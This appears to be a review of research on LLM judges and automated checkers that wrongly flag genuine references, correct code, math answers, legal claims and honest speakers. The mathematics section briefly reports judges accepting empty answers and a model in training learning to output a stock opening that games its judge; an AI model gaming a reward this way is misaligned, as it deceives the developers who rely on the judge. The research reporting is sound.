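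DBLP is public, so the models have probably seen many of its records in training. A model without a search tool can only recognise a genuine paper or judge that it looks plausible, so relying on memory is legitimate. But the resulting false-flag rate won't hold for papers the model has never seen, and most of the twelve models flagged far more genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The newest models also have the most recent training data, so a low rate for them may reflect better judgment or just more memorised papers.

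Small models did much worse. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues tested four of the smaller Qwen3 models, which someone might download to check references on their own computer. The models had 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each flagged more than 95% of all the references it saw, including at least 97.5% of the fakes and between 94.0% and 97.9% of the genuine ones. A flag from such a model is therefore almost no evidence that a reference is fake. Larger size did not help within this family, and the 14-billion model was the worst of the four. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, fell in between, with a detection rate of 86.6% and a false-positive rate of 44.4%.

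The small Qwen3 models were also highly confident, each with a median confidence of 0.95. The much larger Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a median confidence of 0.95 both when they were right and when they were wrong, so a user can't filter out their wrong flags by confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate of the twelve models, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely than almost any other model's did.

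Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged the same genuine references more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Both models were wrong about 274 references in the main set, of which 30 were fakes they missed and 244 were genuine references they flagged. With independent errors at their respective rates, both would have flagged about 192 genuine references. Requiring both models to flag a reference would therefore raise the ratio $d/f$ only to about 1.7, from 1.6 for Qwen3-235B alone. If the errors were independent, the ratio would be 2.1.

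### The same model four months later

Companies that offer models over the internet can change what runs under a model's name. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main set in May 2026 and again in September, with identical prompts and settings.

| | Genuine references flagged, 5 May | Genuine references flagged, 2 September | Fakes flagged, 5 May | Fakes flagged, 2 September |
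|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 15.4% | 75.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 16.1% | 78.1% | 91.6% |

Opus's false-positive rate more than doubled. Both models also caught more fakes, so they improved by most summary scores. But Opus got worse for a conference with few fakes. If 2% of references are fabricated, the precision of its flags fell from 17.6% in May to 10.7% in September. That drop would have moved it from above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.3%, the mark to beat for the highest precision among the twelve models, to below it.

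Much of the change happened quickly. In a run on 30 May, both models already had a false-positive rate of about 16%. Verdicts on individual references also changed, so a reference that passed in spring could be flagged in autumn. When Kim and colleagues compared verdicts on the same references, Opus gave the same label both times for 90% of them and Sonnet for only 75%.

The researchers reached both models through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to AI providers, and they haven't repeated the runs on the developer's own service, so either company could have caused the change. Either way, a venue that tests a judge in May and uses it in September can't assume the judge is still the same. The other ten models have only the May run in the main table, so these data don't show whether they changed too. The newest model in the table, Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026, and its rates should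 not be applied to its successors.

### The same model on different references

The choice of references can change a rate even more than the date does. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics across the sciences and humanities, and checked all 636 citations by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Kim and colleagues turned the journal articles among these citations into a further test set of 172 genuine references and 169 faulty ones. This set improves on the main one because its references came from a chatbot answering ordinary requests and aren't limited to machine learning.

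Three of the four models tested flagged a smaller share of genuine references here than on the main set: Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 10.0% to 2.9%, Sonnet 4.6 from 16.1% to 5.8%, and GPT-5.1 from 41.1% to 28.5%. Qwen3-235B rose from 53.3% to 86.0%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the highest rate went from about five times the lowest to about thirty times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only five genuine references, but it caught only 29% of the faulty ones. Sonnet caught 86.5%, a much better combination of catches and wrong flags. All four models were trained on data from well after these articles came out, so the articles' recency can't explain why GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged genuine references at high rates.

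The genuine half of this set is probably easy to verify, however, because it consists of articles that an older language model had cited correctly from memory, and such articles are likely to be well known. The researchers also left out books, book chapters and websites, about a third of the original citations, because the databases that some tools rely on can't resolve them. Checkers may well have more trouble with these sources.

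A technical fault can easily create wrong flags. In this test, the program that converted the citations dropped the final author from references that ended in "A, B, & C", so the rule-based tool bibtex-updater flagged genuine papers for having incomplete author lists. Kim and colleagues caught the error only because they checked every wrong flag individually. After the fix, the tool still wrongly flagged 13 of the 172 genuine references, for reasons such as a differently punctuated subtitle or online publication a year before print.

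### Zero wrong flags, then 1,379

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, report a far larger change between two sets of references. Their "generated" set combines 3,586 genuine references from open bibliographic collections with 2,500 fakes, which they made by altering titles, authors or other details. Their "real-world" set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and preprint servers. At least two of the researchers reviewed each label, and they dropped references they could not agree on.

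The paper gives counts, from which the following rates can be calculated:

| Checker | Genuine flagged, generated set | Genuine flagged, real-world set | Fakes flagged, generated set | Fakes flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% | 91.4% | 78.4% |
| CiteAudit's own tool | 3.8% | 5.2% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.6% | 10.6% | 43.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
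| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.2% | 26.2% | 67.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 38.2% | 38.2% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 99.0% | 74.7% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set. By the usual rule for zero counts, its true false-positive rate on references of that kind should be below about 0.08%. At that rate, at least 95% of honest papers with 40 references each would get no flags. On the real-world set, the same model flagged 1,379 of 2,889 genuine references, a rate at which nearly every honest paper of that length would get at least one flag. The two results are consistent because the 0.08% limit applies only to references like those in the generated set.

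The most natural explanation for such large changes, that the genuine references were messier, fits GPT-5.2 and GPTZero but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the four models whose rates stayed the same. The generated set uses official records, while manuscripts abbreviate journal names, leave out fields and cite preprints of papers that have since appeared elsewhere. A strict judge might therefore pass every clean record and flag many untidy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead flagged 3,364 of the clean references (94%) and only 756 of the supposedly messy ones (26%).

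Perhaps some models searched the web in one test and answered from memory in the other. Shi and colleagues tried several models through their web interfaces and found that they did not reliably search even when told to. The paper prints the instructions for its own tool but not for the models it was compared with, so readers can't tell whether those models had the same chance to look things up. An update to the model offered under the same name or a fault in the program that reads the verdicts could also cause a jump, and the paper gives no evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

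Shi and colleagues nevertheless say that the two sets agree closely, and that this supports using the generated set as a stand-in for real citations. Their statistical evidence covers only one tool, GPTZero, and only fakes. GPTZero caught 1,809 of 2,500 fakes in one set and 338 of 467 in the other, or 72.4% both times. A chi-square test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would allow, found no such difference ($p = 0.994$).

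By contrast, the same test shows a significant difference for GPTZero, which flagged 623 of 3,586 genuine references in the generated set and 1,358 of 2,889 in the real-world set. The chi-square value is about 660, and the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 3.84.

The generated and real-world sets rank the eight checkers in a similar order for detection, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For false-positive rates, the correlation is only 0.12. The generated set therefore helps somewhat in predicting which tools will catch real-world fakes, but is almost no help in predicting which will flag genuine references. The checker with the fewest wrong flags on the generated set had the most on the real-world set.

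The close agreements in the table are puzzling too. The false-positive rates of Llama, Gemini, Mixtral and Qwen differ between the sets by less than 0.04 percentage points. In samples of this size, chance alone would usually produce a difference of around one point, even if a model treated both kinds of reference alike. Such close agreement in four models out of eight is very unlikely. The paper doesn't comment on it, and only the individual verdicts could show what happened. Until somebody repeats the test, neither GPT-5.2's zero nor its 47.7% is a safe guide to the model's behavior.

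### Checkers on whole documents

Conferences receive papers as PDFs, so a tool must extract the references before any judge can check them. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools, including this step where the tool allowed it. They checked all 104 references in three scholarly documents by hand and found that 71 were genuine and 33 had problems, ranging from works that could not be found to wrong authors or venues. The results date from July 2026.

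| Tool | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Problem references flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 18 (55%) |
| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 29 (88%) |
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 31 (94%) |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 32 (97%) |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 24 (73%) |

These tools mainly match references against databases, though RefChecker also uses a language model to search the web when a reference looks suspicious. Yet even the most lenient tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references, and it missed nearly half of the problems. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them on these documents.

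According to Badalova and Mayr, common causes include errors in reading PDFs, sensitivity to formatting and gaps in the databases. Some tools were also used outside the conditions they suit best. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the two-column ACL format, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three local databases, all strongest in computer science and neighbouring fields. Either tool might do better on the papers it was designed for.

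Seventy-one genuine references are too few for precise rates. HalluCiteChecker's measured rate of 28% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 40%, and the real uncertainty is larger because 39 of the genuine references come from one document. The test is still valuable because Badalova and Mayr built none of the five tools, whereas the best results on realistic references are often reported by a tool's own developers. Shi and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 5.2% for their tool on the real-world set, with 95% detection. Kim and colleagues measured 5.1% for bibtex-updater on their main set, with 82% detection. They developed that tool alongside the benchmark's list of fault types, so they leave it out of their ranking and call its score an upper bound.

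It is impossible to say how much of the gap between 5% and 28% or more comes from makers testing their own tools, because the tests also differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues used different references and supplied each one as a record with labelled fields, so the tools didn't have to extract it from a PDF. A fair comparison would run all of these tools on the same documents.

### Genuine citations that a free database lacks

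Court filings allow a closer look at references that are real but hard to find. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short legal texts, including 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs. They planted faults in half of the excerpts: nonexistent cases, case names that don't match the citation, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and claims that the cited case doesn't support. For the other 300 texts, language models summarized court decisions, and the researchers checked the summaries by hand. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations are faulty.

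Five models read 390 of these texts, published in May 2026, and listed the passages they considered faulty. In one version of the test they answered directly, and in the other they could take up to 30 steps, such as searching the web or looking up a case in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5 did best. With searches, it found 82.8% of the faults, up from 63.1% without, and its precision rose from 42.9% to 47.6%, which means more than half of its flags were still wrong. The other four models had a precision between 15% and 28% with searches. Searching helped all five find more faults, but it also led Gemini 2.5 Flash to raise more wrong flags, lowering its precision from 27.8% to 20.2%. In ordinary briefs, where far fewer than a quarter of citations are faulty, precision would be lower for every model.

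The main results include no false-positive rate because the models pick out passages instead of ruling on each citation. Liu and colleagues do report how many citations were flagged in one group of genuine ones. Their source briefs contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about one in ten. Most of these use the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, which are paid databases. The researchers planted no faults in the unmatched citations, 129 of which ended up in the test.

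Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of the 129 citations, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 24 of the citations through web pages or wider searches and left 60 undecided, so its lower rate does not mean it found the rest.

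## Benchmark tests on code, mathematics and claims

A judge that flags a genuine reference often lacks something it needs, such as a database that lists the paper. But judges also reject correct short programs when the prompt contains both the code and the requirement it should meet. The five models that Jin and Chen tested rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of correct programs, depending on the model, the exercises and the prompt, so missing records can't be the only cause of wrong flags. On mathematics and legal claims, other researchers found that judges mostly made the opposite error of accepting incorrect items.

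### The same programs under three prompts

Jin and Chen used over 700 tasks from three public collections of Python exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct and one buggy program for the same requirement, so half the programs were faulty. The shortest of the three prompts asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both and a fix. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

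| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
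| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, its wrong flags rose from 184 under the shortest prompt to 451 under the fullest, while its misses fell from 19 to almost none. It therefore added at least 14 wrong flags for each additional bug it caught. On HumanEval, a "no" from GPT-4o multiplied the odds of a bug by 3.7 under the shortest prompt but by only 1.4 under the fullest.

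Asking for an explanation did not always make a model stricter. When asked for one, Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three collections, and on HumanEval it also missed more bugs (14.6%, up from 6.7%). Claude rejected slightly fewer correct programs on MBPP. But when the prompt also asked for a fix, every model rejected more correct programs on every collection than it did under the shortest prompt.

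Some of those increases may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the fullest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. GPT-4o's rates are almost the same in both sets (70.7% on HumanEval and 88.7% on MBPP in the second). Claude's rate on HumanEval is ten points higher in the second set, and Gemini's rates there are lower than under the shortest prompt on all three collections. The effect is therefore solid for GPT-4o but doubtful for Gemini.

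Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so if the models followed the instructions, the explanation came too late to influence the verdict, and the request for it must have made GPT-4o stricter. Asking what is wrong and how to fix it may imply that something is wrong.

An earlier version of Jin and Chen's study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), supports this reading. They tested two prompts that ask the model to write more but not to fix the code. One has the model list what the requirement demands and check the code against each item. The other has it describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs when asked for a verdict alone, 28.0% with the checklist and 14.6% with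 the comparison. Asking for a longer answer therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge harsher.

However, the gains were uneven, and the checklist raised GPT-4o's rejection rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. The earlier version also tested only correct programs, so its results can't show whether the new prompts made the models more accurate or just more lenient. GPT-4o's starting rate on HumanEval was 47.6%, far above the 26.2% in the later version, so the size of these effects is less well established than their direction.

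Some of the rejections counted as wrong may be justified because the requirements are vague. All five models had their highest verdict-only rejection rates on MBPP, where most requirements are a single sentence. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may reflect just one of several reasonable readings of its requirement.

### Reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong flags by the main reason given:

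| Reason for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic error, usually without an input on which the program fails | 48.2% |
| Invented requirement | 14.1% |
| Boundary error, such as "less than" where the model wants "at most" | 13.2% |
| Misread specification | 11.7% |
| Everything else | 12.8% |

Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were not simply being fussy about good practice.

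For example, suppose the requirement is "return the numbers in a list that are greater than a given limit", and the program is `return [x for x in numbers if x > limit]`. Given the list 3, 8, 5, 8 and a limit of 5, it correctly returns 8 and 8. An invented requirement would be that the program should remove the duplicate. A boundary complaint would be that the 5 should be included, though the requirement is "greater than". A misreading of the specification would be that the program should return a count of the numbers. Anyone can settle these three objections by rereading the requirement. But if the explanation is only that "the filtering logic is incomplete", the programmer has nothing specific to check and must go through the whole program. Nearly half of the explanations were of this kind.

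The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o's did so 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini's did so 147 times, mostly when it passed a program and then described a defect in it.

Even correct flags often came with the wrong diagnosis. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. GPT-4o also graded the explanations, so these figures depend on an LLM judge too. "This will return the wrong result" is true of almost any buggy program, so a judge can write it without having found the bug. A proposed fix is more useful evidence than an explanation because a programmer can run it, and Jin and Chen built a filter based on this idea.

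### Newer models and real software

All five of these models are now old. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Newer tests mostly use changes to real software projects, and few of them measure wrong flags in the same way.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on thirty pull requests (proposed code changes), five of which had nothing wrong with them. Each model reviewed every change five times against the project's conventions and had to fix any problems the change introduced. The models usually edited the five correct changes anyway. When they instead had to act on findings from an outside checker, which reported nothing to act on for those five changes, they left the code alone.

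An edit is weaker evidence than a "no", since a model might tidy up code it considers correct. The agents also couldn't compile anything or run tests, and Wynter's company sells the checker. Still, this is some evidence that recent models find things to change in correct work when asked to fix its problems. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) likewise found that code review agents designed to find every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings alongside the real ones.

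Language models also invent requirements when they write tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examines 30 programming tasks whose model-written tests needed revision. Before revision, the tests rejected 68.0% of the correct solutions from one model and 80.9% of those from another, often because they checked for details of the original solution that the task did not require. Revising the tests lowered these rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but raised the share of incorrect solutions they accepted by 16 to 18 points. The tasks were chosen because their tests had problems, and another language model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which solutions were correct.

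Wrong rejections of real bug fixes seem to be less common. Iyengar reports on an agent that made one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, and correctly fixed 32.5% of them. An LLM verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 then rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes, which left 25.1% of the issues with a correct fix.

In security work, the usual error can be missing a real vulnerability. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gave models vulnerable code to repair and checked each repair by running a known attack against it. Many models simply answered "No Vulnerabilities Found". The paper suggests that training had taught the models to avoid false alarms, but it did not test that explanation.

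### Mathematics

In mathematics, judges lean towards accepting answers. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Counting each rejection as a flag, the false-positive rate was 6.9% and the detection rate was 49.3%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of an error by about seven, nearly twice as much as in GPT-4o's best result on HumanEval.

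Adding more judges barely changed the results on MATH-500. Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts, instead of using one, raised the acceptance of correct answers to 95.5% and of wrong answers to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting helps only when most judges reject the wrong answer, and on MATH-500 most judges accepted many of the wrong answers.

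Gupta and Joshi, whose survey found the same tendency, describe some judges that would accept answers with no content. A single symbol, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:", made Llama-3-70B accept a wrong answer 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. These are deliberate tricks, but a model in training can also discover them. In one experiment, 94% of a model's outputs turned into that stock opening. Developers who use judges to reward models therefore have good reason to worry more about misses than about wrong flags.

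One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to catch. A more lenient cut-off score for accepting answers would also reject fewer correct ones.

Rule-based checkers also err towards rejection, mostly because of formatting. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a language model.

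A judge that leans toward accepting answers to easy problems can lean toward rejecting answers to hard ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, working without a reference answer, that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. It also caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

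Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a similar effect in code. Li had several LLM judges assess bug fixes by 35 versions of a coding agent, and used the projects' own tests to decide which fixes worked. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed fixes the judges accepted, even when Li compared agents on the same tasks. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent showed the same pattern. If this continues, misses will become a bigger problem as models improve, at least for work written by models.

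### Claims and the sources cited for them

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. Checking for support is harder than checking that the work exists, and two tests of it gave nearly opposite results.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o sentences from computer-science papers and asked whether the paper cited in each was right for the sentence. Human authors had chosen all the citations, but GPT-4o accepted only 16% or 17% of them when it saw just the cited paper's abstract. With the full text it accepted 36% to 38%, depending on whether the prompt included examples. Choi and colleagues blame limited knowledge of the field and oversensitivity to wording, for instance when a paper uses a slightly different term from the sentence that cites it.

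Some of those rejections are understandable, because authors often cite a paper for a detail missing from its abstract, and a judge that sees only the abstract can't confirm it. But GPT-4o still rejected over 60% of the citations when it had the full text, which should contain the detail. Its strictness did at least keep it from accepting any wrong citations in this test.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested LLM judges on legal claims and found that they accept too many. Lawyers often follow a case citation with a few words in brackets that say what the court held. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 3,396 such descriptions for 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of them were accurate. Half contradicted the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's view to a dissenting judge. The remaining quarter added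 something not in the decision, such as a precedent it never cited. Seven models were given one claim at a time with the full decision, and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

| Models' verdict | Accurate claims | Claims that contradicted the decision | Claims with no basis in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 97.8% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| "Refuted" | 2.0% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
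| "Not found" | 0.2% | 1.4% | 79.2% |

The models wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the accurate claims. They did worst on claims with no basis in the decision, accepting an average of 15.4% of them. The rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also rejected about 11% of the accurate claims, so leniency alone does not explain its errors. Invented precedents were the hardest to catch, and Llama caught only 24% of them.

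Not all of those misses are clearly errors. One claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the statute, which does cover that offence. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the words don't appear in the decision, but most of the models accepted it, and a lawyer might too. The example shows how models fill gaps in a text from their own knowledge, and that the label depends on how literally one reads "supported".

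Several differences could explain why GPT-4o rejected most citations while these models accepted nearly all accurate claims. Most of these models are newer than GPT-4o. The legal claims were also written directly from the decisions, so an accurate one should match its source closely, while a researcher may cite a long paper for a passing remark. The legal result probably understates how hard it is to check citations in ordinary writing.

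Giving an LLM judge the right answer doesn't eliminate wrong flags. *Veritas* (2026) examines the LLM judge that scores a 500-task benchmark by comparing each answer with a list of facts. When the answer was an exact copy of that list, the judge still missed at least one fact on 25 tasks. On 72 tasks it changed its verdict when given the same input again. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were off by 4%.

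### Honest speakers

A judge has the least evidence when it must decide whether a person is lying without any outside facts to check. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash watched or listened to people in 12 studies. It judged 71.7% of the statements people made about their friends to be true, but when people denied cheating under questioning, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a news article from Markowitz's university, reports the model's accuracy in one of the studies. The model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, which means it called 80.5% of the honest speakers liars. Its accusations were almost worthless as evidence because it accused honest people nearly as often as liars.

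Newer models than Gemini 1.5 Flash are not much better at this. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) collected 39,200 verdicts from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 written statements and transcripts, about half of them truthful. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, slightly better than chance and about the same as people's.

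Each prompt described one of seven theories of how people lie. According to the "verifiability approach", honest people offer details that someone could check, while liars avoid them. Models given that theory judged only 32.2% of statements truthful. Models given "truth-default theory", which holds that most people are honest most of the time, judged 88.1% truthful. Average accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories, so the theories changed how often the models judged statements truthful but did little to help them tell lies from truths. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the models used the theory as a decision rule when the statement itself contained little evidence.

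### What separates the two leans

The table compares the main results. The last column is $d/f$, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of a fault.

| Test | Genuine items flagged | Faulty items flagged | $d/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on speakers, one study | 80.5% | 85.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 100% | 1.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM on mathematics | 39.2% | 98.0% | 2.5 |
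| GPT-4o on HumanEval, verdict only | 26.2% | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| Eight judges on MATH-500 | 6.9% | 49.3% | 7.1 |
| Seven models on legal claims | 2.2% | 92.0% | 42 |

The faults differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It shows that a tendency to accept items and a low $d/f$ are separate problems. The MATH-500 judges miss half of all errors, but their flags are better evidence than those of GPT-4o, which misses almost none.

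The kind of task explains part of the difference. A wrong answer from a capable model usually reads well, so a judge has to find the faulty step to reject it. A correct answer to a very hard problem may be difficult to follow, and the judge that rejected 49.0% of such answers seems to have mistaken its own difficulty in following them for errors. Unfamiliar references may cause wrong flags for a similar reason.

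The evidence available to a model also matters. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many of the citations that people had chosen when it had the full text instead of the abstract. The legal models were given the whole decision and rarely flagged an accurate claim. In the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, models had to find the cases themselves, and more than half of even the best model's flags were wrong. However, the two legal tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to evidence alone. Evidence also can't explain the results on code, because GPT-4o had the same requirement and the same program under all three prompts.

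Only the question changed in that comparison. The experiments with theories of lying show the effect of wording more broadly, because they shifted the models' judgments in both directions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that even when a judge only had to choose the better of two programs, small additions to the prompt, such as a cue about authority, systematically skewed the choice. But a user can't count on a particular instruction to work. Markowitz and Levine describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost everyone truthful, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. In their own 2025 study, telling Gemini to act as an FBI agent instead of an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

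## Experiments on why genuine items are flagged

The comparisons so far suggest several causes of wrong flags, but most are between different models or tasks, so several things changed at once. Kim and colleagues also ran experiments on references, each changing mainly one thing: the wording of the prompt, the age of the papers, the rule for combining database searches, or the model's access to search tools.

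### The wording of the prompt

Four models judged the same 150 references, 69 of them genuine, under four versions of the prompt. The standard version contains the five questions described earlier, followed by a list of 14 defined types of fault for the model to choose from. One alternative drops that list, one encourages "uncertain" verdicts, and one shortens the instructions. The table gives the share of genuine references that each model flagged.

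| Model | Standard prompt | No list of faults | "Uncertain" encouraged | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Every model had its highest false-positive rate under the standard prompt. The best alternative lowered the rate by 37 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 30 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 for Sonnet 4.6, but by only 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1's drop is too large to be chance, because its rate varied by only about one point when Kim and colleagues ran the same prompt three times. The order of the models barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts. The twelve-model comparison described earlier used the standard prompt, so its ranking should hold under other wordings,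 but its false-positive rates would probably be lower.

The models also caught fewer fakes under the other prompts. GPT-5.1's detection rate fell from 91.4% to 72.0% with the short prompt, and Sonnet's fell from 90.9% to 66.7% with the prompt that encouraged "uncertain" verdicts. Those verdicts don't count towards the detection rate or the wrong-flag rate, so some of the drop in wrong flags comes from references that the model declined to judge. GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 19.3% of the references under that prompt, but for only 6.0% under the short one. It made even fewer wrong flags under the short prompt, so it must have passed many genuine references that it flagged under the standard prompt.

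Removing the list of faults from the prompt comes closest to testing whether suggesting a fault makes a model find one. Without the list, GPT-5.1 flagged 29 of the 69 genuine references instead of 40, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 53 instead of 62. Sonnet flagged almost the same number of genuine references, but the share of fakes it caught fell by 16.5 percentage points. The list also defines what counts as a fault, such as citing a real paper at the wrong conference, and models may let such errors pass without it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the list made the models more suspicious or just gave them a broader definition of a fault.

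Better prompt wording also has limits. Kim and colleagues improved the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 with GEPA, an automated search that rewrites a prompt in response to the model's mistakes. On 831 references that the search had not used, the false-positive rate fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. The larger Claude Opus 4.7, using the standard prompt, still did better on both measures, catching 90.0% of fakes in the same set with a false-positive rate of 20.5%.

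A small test varied how much text three newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) could write while reasoning. None flagged more than one of 30 genuine references under any limit, so there were almost no false flags for longer reasoning to prevent.

### Papers from after the training cutoff

Kim and colleagues tested how models without search tools handle newer papers, using 300 genuine references from machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025 and 148 fakes. They also tested genuine biomedical papers from 2021–2023 and 2026. The table gives the share of genuine references flagged in each group. Where a company has not published a model's training cutoff, the table uses the latest cutoff possible given the model's release date.

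| Model | Training cutoff | Machine learning, 2021–23 | Machine learning, 2024–25 | Biomedicine, 2021–23 | Biomedicine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by Oct 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 12.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by Aug 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% | 1.3% | 99.1% |
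| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 10.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | by Oct 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | by Aug 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | by mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jun 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | by Jun 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% | 55.3% | 100% |

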